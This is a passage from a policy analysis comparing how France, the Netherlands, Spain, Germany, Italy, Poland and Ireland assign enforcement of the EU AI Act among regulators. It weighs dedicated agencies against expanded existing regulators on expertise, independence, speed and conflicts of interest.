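The French government announced its scheme on 9 September 2025, more than five weeks after the EU deadline, and made it subject to parliament's approval. It gives three regulators most of the work outside product safety: the CNIL, which enforces data protection law; the DGCCRF, the economy ministry's directorate for consumer protection and competition; and Arcom, the media regulator.

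| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| CNIL (15 uses) | Biometrics, education, employment, essential services outside finance, law enforcement and border control; elections, with Arcom; AI in justice that the courts do not use themselves; most prohibited practices, including live facial recognition by police; notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation |
| DGCCRF (14 uses) | Vocational training; social scoring, with the CNIL; manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, chatbots, generated content and deepfakes, with Arcom; toys, and six other product groups with other authorities |
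| Arcom (7 uses) | The areas shared with the CNIL and the DGCCRF; AI-written text on matters of public interest |
| ACPR, the banking and insurance supervisor | Essential financial services provided by financial institutions |
| Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes | AI used by judicial authorities |
| Security officials in the economy and environment ministries | Critical infrastructure |
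| Eight other product authorities | Products such as lifts, boats, radio equipment and medical devices |

Both countries assign AI in hiring, policing and border control to their data protection authorities, but they differ on transparency. The Dutch draft gives supervision of the transparency rules mainly to the AP, while France gives most of it to its consumer and media regulators, which already deal with misleading sales practices and broadcast content. The French approach puts deepfakes under authorities that know the subject, but it creates more overlap, because the government's summary chart lists both the DGCCRF and Arcom for chatbots, deepfakes and manipulation without showing where one authority's responsibility ends.

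France also divides coordination between two bodies, both in the economy ministry, whose tasks include promoting French industry. The directorate for enterprise (DGE) sets strategy and represents France on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The directorate for competition and consumer protection (DGCCRF) handles day-to-day coordination and is the single point of contact. As in the Netherlands, an independent data protection authority would supervise AI used in policing and border control, but the DGCCRF, as the public's main point of contact, would not be independent of government.

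### Shared experts in place of an agency

Dividing supervision among so many authorities creates a staffing problem. A toy inspector can judge whether a toy is safe, but may never have tested a machine-learning model. A country can concentrate AI specialists in a new agency, as Spain has done. Each authority could instead hire its own specialists, but they would then compete for scarce staff, which the German government wanted to avoid.

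The French scheme instead relies on two existing groups of specialists. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how to test whether systems withstand attacks. PEReN, a state unit of data scientists and engineers, helps public authorities examine digital platforms and their algorithms. These experts would supply the technical analysis when an authority checks whether an AI system complies with the Act. The authority would remain responsible for the case, apply the law and decide on any penalty.

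For example, if the CNIL were investigating a recruitment tool, PEReN could test whether the tool treated similar applicants differently, and the CNIL would decide whether the tool's maker had broken the Act. The same PEReN specialists could later help the DGCCRF with a case involving a toy, using what they had learned from the first.

The scheme would give France some of the benefits of a specialist agency without having to pay to set one up or move powers away from existing regulators. But shared experts can replace only an agency's technical staff. Neither ANSSI nor PEReN could settle a disagreement between the CNIL and Arcom over what the Act means, and neither would be responsible for uses that no authority covered. Both also have other work, so several large investigations at once could leave smaller authorities waiting. In the Netherlands, the experts would work inside the two coordinating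 authorities, which could make it easier to turn technical findings into common guidance, but the AP and the RDI might then put their own cases first.

### The French bill

The bill to watch is DDADUE, one of a series that adapts French law to EU rules in many fields at once. The Senate's economic affairs committee adopted its articles, including those on digital matters, on 4 February 2026 (Sénat, *Ddadue 2026*, 2026). The full chamber passed the bill at first reading on 18 February (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, 2026). The Government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which normally requires only one reading in each chamber before a joint committee tries to settle any differences.

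The DDADUE bill may either designate the AI authorities directly or authorise the Government to do so by ordinance, a decree with the force of law. An ordinance would add months, because passing the bill would not by itself give the authorities their powers. In the part of the bill on the supervision of insurers, the Senate gave the Government six months after the law's publication to adopt ordinances, and then three months to submit a bill ratifying them.

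The Senate vote is the last confirmed stage of the bill as of December 2026. To find out whether a French authority has powers under the AI Act, a company would need to check Légifrance, the official law database, for the final law and any ordinance made under it.

### What regulators can do without the new laws

Companies in both countries must already obey the parts of the AI Act that apply, including the bans and, since August 2026, the transparency duties. But the economics ministry confirmed in its letter that the Dutch authorities will receive their tasks and powers only when the implementation act enters into force. The AFM states that it cannot supervise the rules before it is formally designated. The French authorities are in a similar position until a law or ordinance designates them.

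Until then, regulators can use the laws they already enforce. The Dutch consumer authority can act against algorithms that mislead customers, and the RDI can check algorithms that affect the security of telecoms networks. Data protection law applies more widely, because many AI systems process personal data. The CNIL fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and the AP fined it €30.5 million in 2024, for building a database from photographs collected online. The AI Act now bans the untargeted scraping of facial images for such databases.

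These powers do not cover every breach of the AI Act. A company that publishes an unlabelled, realistic AI-generated video of a flood in a real city may breach the Act's transparency duties without misusing anyone's personal data or misleading a customer. Until they have the necessary powers, the AP and Arcom could not fine the company under the Act.

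## A dedicated agency or an expanded regulator: the arguments tested

The following comparison shows how the five countries would supervise a tool that ranks CVs for a private employer, a model that scores a bank's loan applicants, and facial recognition software for the police.

| State and legal basis | CV-screening tool | Bank's credit-scoring model | Police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
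| Spain: bill, in Congress since June 2026 | AESIA | Bank of Spain | CGPJ, the judiciary's governing council |
| Germany: law in force since 29 July 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur | BaFin | Independent chamber for the federal police; Länder authorities for Länder police |
| Italy: law in force since October 2025, decree on powers pending when last reported | ACN | Bank of Italy | ACN on the wording of the law, but doubtful under Article 74(8) |
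| Netherlands: draft of April 2026 | AP | DNB | AP |
| France: government scheme of September 2025, bill in parliament | CNIL | ACPR | CNIL |

Only the German row describes settled powers, which the Bundesnetzagentur has held since the law took effect. Italy's draft decree reached parliament on 3 July 2026, according to the August dossier of the Congreso de los Diputados. The decree's title mentions the authorities' powers and the use of AI in training but not policing, so the last Italian cell may stay open even after the Government adopts the decree. In France, the Senate's version of the DDADUE bill authorises the Government to take the measures needed to apply the AI Act, which suggests that the French authorities would get their powers from a later ordinance.

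### How much EU law has already decided

The credit-scoring column is uniform because Article 74(6) assigns AI in financial services to financial supervisors. A state can name another authority only in appropriate circumstances and only if it ensures coordination.

Countries differ most on who should supervise police use of AI, even though Article 74(8) limits their choice to data protection authorities or equally independent bodies. Article 43 also gives this supervisor the unusual duty of certifying any biometric system that needs outside certification before the police can use it, and Spain's bill repeats the rule. The CGPJ would therefore need people who can test facial recognition software. It could borrow them from AESIA, since the bill lets AESIA give other authorities technical help by agreement.

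Governments were free to choose which authority would oversee AI used in hiring, and they chose a new agency, a network regulator, a cybersecurity agency and two data protection authorities. They are similarly free to choose between a dedicated agency and an expanded regulator for education, critical infrastructure, most of the bans, the transparency duties and the single point of contact. EU law already determines much of the choice in product safety, finance and policing.

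*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, argues that no country can have a single AI regulator, because nobody can regulate banks or lifts without regulating the AI inside them. This argument rules out one agency with every power, which none of the five countries has proposed, but it doesn't settle who should supervise the CV tool.

### Why "centralised" and "federated" mislead

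*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a mapping of 30 European countries for the Irish research centre ADAPT, classes 20 of them as federated, meaning that they spread enforcement across existing authorities under a designated national one. Eight are classed as centralised because they created or empowered a primary body, and two remain undefined.

Spain, Germany and the Netherlands are all in the centralised group, but the Dutch draft names ten authorities and the Spanish government calls its own system decentralised. Italy counts as federated, although its law names one main supervisor and three financial ones. Most countries have both a leading body and several sector authorities, so the label depends on which a researcher emphasises. Austria, Belgium and Estonia also count as centralised, but none of them had appointed a market surveillance authority as of 17 June 2026,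 according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

Counting authorities is no easier than labelling systems. ADAPT's database contains 72 bodies, while CMS counts about 2,000. CMS's figure comes from an EU list of product regulators in 38 categories, including textile labelling and tobacco, and many of these regulators may never handle an AI case. CMS also treats the list as evidence that every state met its duty to name AI authorities, but the Future of Life Institute found that only nine had designated both kinds.

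*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) compares the 14 national plans public in July 2025. Each plan named between one and thirteen market surveillance authorities, and half named three or fewer. The study leaves out product regulators that a national law does not expressly name, so a country with a low count can still have many authorities. The data also predate the French scheme and the Dutch draft, and the German entry is based on a draft from before the 2025 election.

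According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, ten states had chosen or proposed their communications regulator as the main or coordinating authority, or were expected to choose it. Germany's choice of a network regulator is therefore fairly typical, while Spain's new agency is unusual.

### New bodies in Poland and Ireland

Poland is the closest parallel to Spain. Its Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems would create a Commission on Development and Safety of AI as market surveillance authority and single point of contact, with the digital minister as notifying authority. Earlier drafts gave seats to representatives of existing regulators, including those for competition and finance. That would bring sector knowledge into the new body instead of leaving cases with each regulator. The Polish data protection authority had wanted a role, as Pinto notes, but the plan did not make it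 a supervisor under the Act.

The lower house adopted the act on 11 June 2026, and as of 17 June the act was awaiting the upper house's approval. It also needs the president's signature and publication in the *Dziennik Ustaw*, the official journal, before the commission can use its powers.

Ireland started with existing regulators and is adding a new body. A 2025 statutory instrument designated 15 of the regulators as market surveillance authorities, with the enterprise minister as single point of contact for now. The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026, introduced on 24 June, would establish an AI Office, Oifig IS na hÉireann, as an independent statutory body to coordinate the sector authorities and take over as contact point. The bill would also regulate how the authorities share information and set penalties.

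The Irish government aimed to open the office by 2 August 2026, but the bill was still in parliament that month. The delay does less damage than it would in Poland, because Ireland has already designated the 15 authorities. Ireland fits both Pinto's classification as a state with a new body and ADAPT's classification as federated.

### Technical skill and knowledge of the sector

Supporters of concentrated supervision point to the shortage of AI specialists. A team that has tested one system for discrimination can reuse much of the method on the next, whether the system ranks job applicants or students. The KI Bundesverband, the German industry association, argued that specialised, technically competent and independent supervision encourages uniform enforcement and gives companies legal certainty. But it was welcoming the German chamber, so its argument supports placing specialists inside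 an existing regulator as much as creating a separate agency.

The Spanish government divided market surveillance for the opposite reason, to use each supervisor's knowledge of its field. An engineer can test the CV tool by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. But deciding whether a gap in employment is a fair criterion for a particular job takes knowledge of work and employment law.

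Under certain conditions, the Act lets authorities demand the source code of a high-risk system, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. A country can still pool engineers without moving legal responsibility, as France plans to do with PEReN and ANSSI. The EU also has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts that can support national authorities on request, which should help small states most.

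Concentrated expertise is therefore a good reason to have a shared technical team. To justify a dedicated agency, its supporters would also have to show that the team works better when it also decides cases itself, and no country has yet handled enough cases to test that. AESIA was also still small in 2025.

### The case for data protection authorities

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended in a statement of 16 July 2024 that states designate its members as market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and as single points of contact. The Law Society of Ireland's *Give data watchdogs key AI role* quotes the Board on the "experience and expertise" its members had gained from guidance and enforcement. The Board's other main argument was independence. Germany's data protection authorities had already asked for the role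 that spring, as reported in heise online's *Germany's data protection authorities also want to enforce the AI Act*.

Data protection authorities' claim to experience is well founded. Bertrand du Marais, a commissioner at the CNIL, cited its enforcement actions on facial recognition at a conference covered by the IAPP (2024), a privacy professionals' association. Joanna Mazur, in *What should be the role of DPAs*, reports that most data protection authorities had enforced the rules in cases about automated decisions, and considers them well suited to overseeing high-risk systems. The EU also chose a data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor, to oversee AI in its own institutions.

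Having the data protection authority enforce the AI Act also has a practical advantage. These authorities keep their existing powers whoever enforces the Act, so they oversee any CV tool that processes personal data. The tool's developer would deal with one authority for both sets of rules in the Netherlands and France, but with two in Spain, Germany and Italy. Paweł Hajduk warned in *AI Act and GDPR* that such parallel structures could create legal uncertainty.

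The main objection to choosing data protection authorities is that the AI Act regulates products on a market, including machinery and critical infrastructure that may process no personal data. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, told members of the European Parliament that many commentators had read the EU's own arrangement as a suggestion to member states. But *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (Wiewiórowski, 2026) says states chose differently, mostly because of the scope of "the market". The German government also cited the authorities' focus on fundamental rights, which is an odd reason to exclude them because the Act protects those rights. Another objection is that the Board was recommending its own members.

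Wiewiórowski's office has placed its AI Act work in a unit separate from data protection and is considering new internal rules on cooperation between the two. The Dutch draft requires a similar separation at the AP. Separation protects each role, but it also gives up some of the shared knowledge that made a data protection authority an attractive choice.

Governments have accepted part of the Board's case. In nine of the 14 plans Pinto studied, the data protection authority became a market surveillance authority, but only Luxembourg also made it the contact point. None of the five countries in the table has done so. Splitting the roles this way is sensible because the Board's argument is strong for hiring, policing and border control, but much weaker for coordinating the regulators of lifts and power grids.

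### Independence from government

Parliament can write independence into a new agency's founding law, as the Irish bill would do for the AI Office. An existing regulator may be under a ministry, and moving it out of the ministry can disrupt its other work. Germany avoided that by creating a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur.

But a new agency is not necessarily independent. AESIA is the newest of the main supervisors in the table and has ministry officials on its board, while the AP and the CNIL were independent long before the AI Act. Some governments have kept the work under more direct ministerial control. Hungary made its Minister for Enterprise Development both market surveillance authority and single point of contact, according to the Future of Life Institute.

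A supervisor's independence depends on rules about who appoints its leaders, who can dismiss them, who may give them instructions and who controls the budget. In its opinion on Italy, the European Commission insisted on such guarantees for sensitive public uses but did not require a new authority. By this test, AESIA's problem is its design, which Spain could fix by statute while keeping the agency.

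### Speed and the cost of starting

Existing regulators already have inspectors, lawyers, offices and a working procedure for fines. Pinto accepts that a new authority may lose time organising itself, but sees a compensating benefit in being able to build its structure around the Act from the start.

The record so far favours existing bodies. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed nine states as having named both kinds of authority, and all nine relied on existing regulators, agencies or ministers. Spain founded AESIA in 2023 but still has no law giving the agency the power to fine. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública points out that the Spanish sandbox came before the EU required one. But the ministry ran that sandbox, so the early start is little evidence of the value of an agency.

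Using existing regulators does not guarantee speed either. The Netherlands and France, neither of which is building an agency, are still waiting for legislation. Pinto traces the delays across Europe to disputes over the division of powers, slow legislative procedures and national politics. In France, negotiations among the authorities reportedly took months. A dedicated agency avoids some of that bargaining if it takes on most of the work, but Spain divided the work among several authorities, so it has had delays both from building an agency and from dividing powers.

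The difference in running costs is smaller than it looks, because Germany expected to need about as many AI posts as Spain planned for AESIA. An established authority also has to find staff. Wiewiórowski moved officers from other units to the AI team and recruited more with budget support from the European Parliament. A new agency's extra costs come mostly in its first years, when it pays to set up the premises, recruitment and administration that an older regulator already has.

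### One door for companies and citizens

Start-ups with questions about the AI Act and citizens with complaints would rather go to one authority than work out which of ten or seventeen is responsible. Pinto sees an expansive bureaucracy emerging just as the EU is trying to simplify its digital rules, and gives France as a notable example.

A country can offer one place to bring questions and complaints without having a single supervisor. AESIA would run a complaints desk under the Spanish bill, and the Bundesnetzagentur already runs one. The Act requires every country to name a single point of contact, but Pinto observes that it mentions the role only four times and never defines its tasks. A contact point could so either give companies guidance or simply forward their letters.

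After a complaint arrives, the harder problem is that two authorities may interpret the same rule differently. Zhou (2025) found that reliance on national authorities had made data protection enforcement inconsistent and inefficient, and expects similar problems under the AI Act. A dedicated agency in each country would not prevent Spain and Poland from disagreeing. Article 81 of the Act provides a procedure for some of these conflicts. If another state or the Commission objects to a national measure against an AI system, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified.

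There are often fewer ways to settle disagreements between authorities within one country. The European Data Protection Board can't help, because its task is to keep data protection law consistent and it has no role in enforcing the AI Act. Germany's law allows for a joint committee that could bring the authorities together, but companies may still need a court to settle the disagreement. A dedicated agency solves this problem only where it takes over the authorities' cases. Poland's commission could do that for much of the market, but Ireland's office would leave 15 authorities in place.

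### Helping the industry while policing it

An authority that advises companies, runs their tests and promotes the technology may be reluctant to fine them later. Poland's commission has both "development" and "safety" in its name. According to the Normenkontrollrat (2026), the council that reviews the cost of German legislation, Germany's law covers both market surveillance and the promotion of innovation, and its stated aim is innovation-friendly implementation with little bureaucracy. A government that judges its supervisor by that aim could easily treat few penalties as success.

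Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail?* (2017) examined American agencies that combine regulation with other missions, including the one that oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Gulf oil spill. Carrigan concluded that keeping such missions together can sometimes be better than separating them, which is a reason not to assume that a single-purpose body will always perform better. The finding applies only partly to AI Act authorities, because the book did not compare new agencies with expanded ones. AESIA also has several purposes, even though it deals with a single subject. It advises companies, is due to run a sandbox and would impose fines.

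Much of this combination comes from the Act, which places regulatory sandboxes with the authorities that enforce it. In the preamble to its bill, the Spanish government defends the arrangement on the grounds that companies need sandbox advice that matches the standards supervisors will apply later. That is a good reason to connect the two tasks, but it doesn't explain why the ministry that promotes Spanish AI should also control the supervisor. La Moncloa's slides on the bill list AESIA among Spain's achievements in AI, alongside more than €1.5 billion for spreading the technology.

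A shortage of staff can also favour industry. The KI Bundesverband praised a rule in the German draft under which a company's request to test a high-risk system in real conditions would be approved if the authority did not respond within 30 days. Under such a rule, an authority with too few staff would approve tests without examining them.
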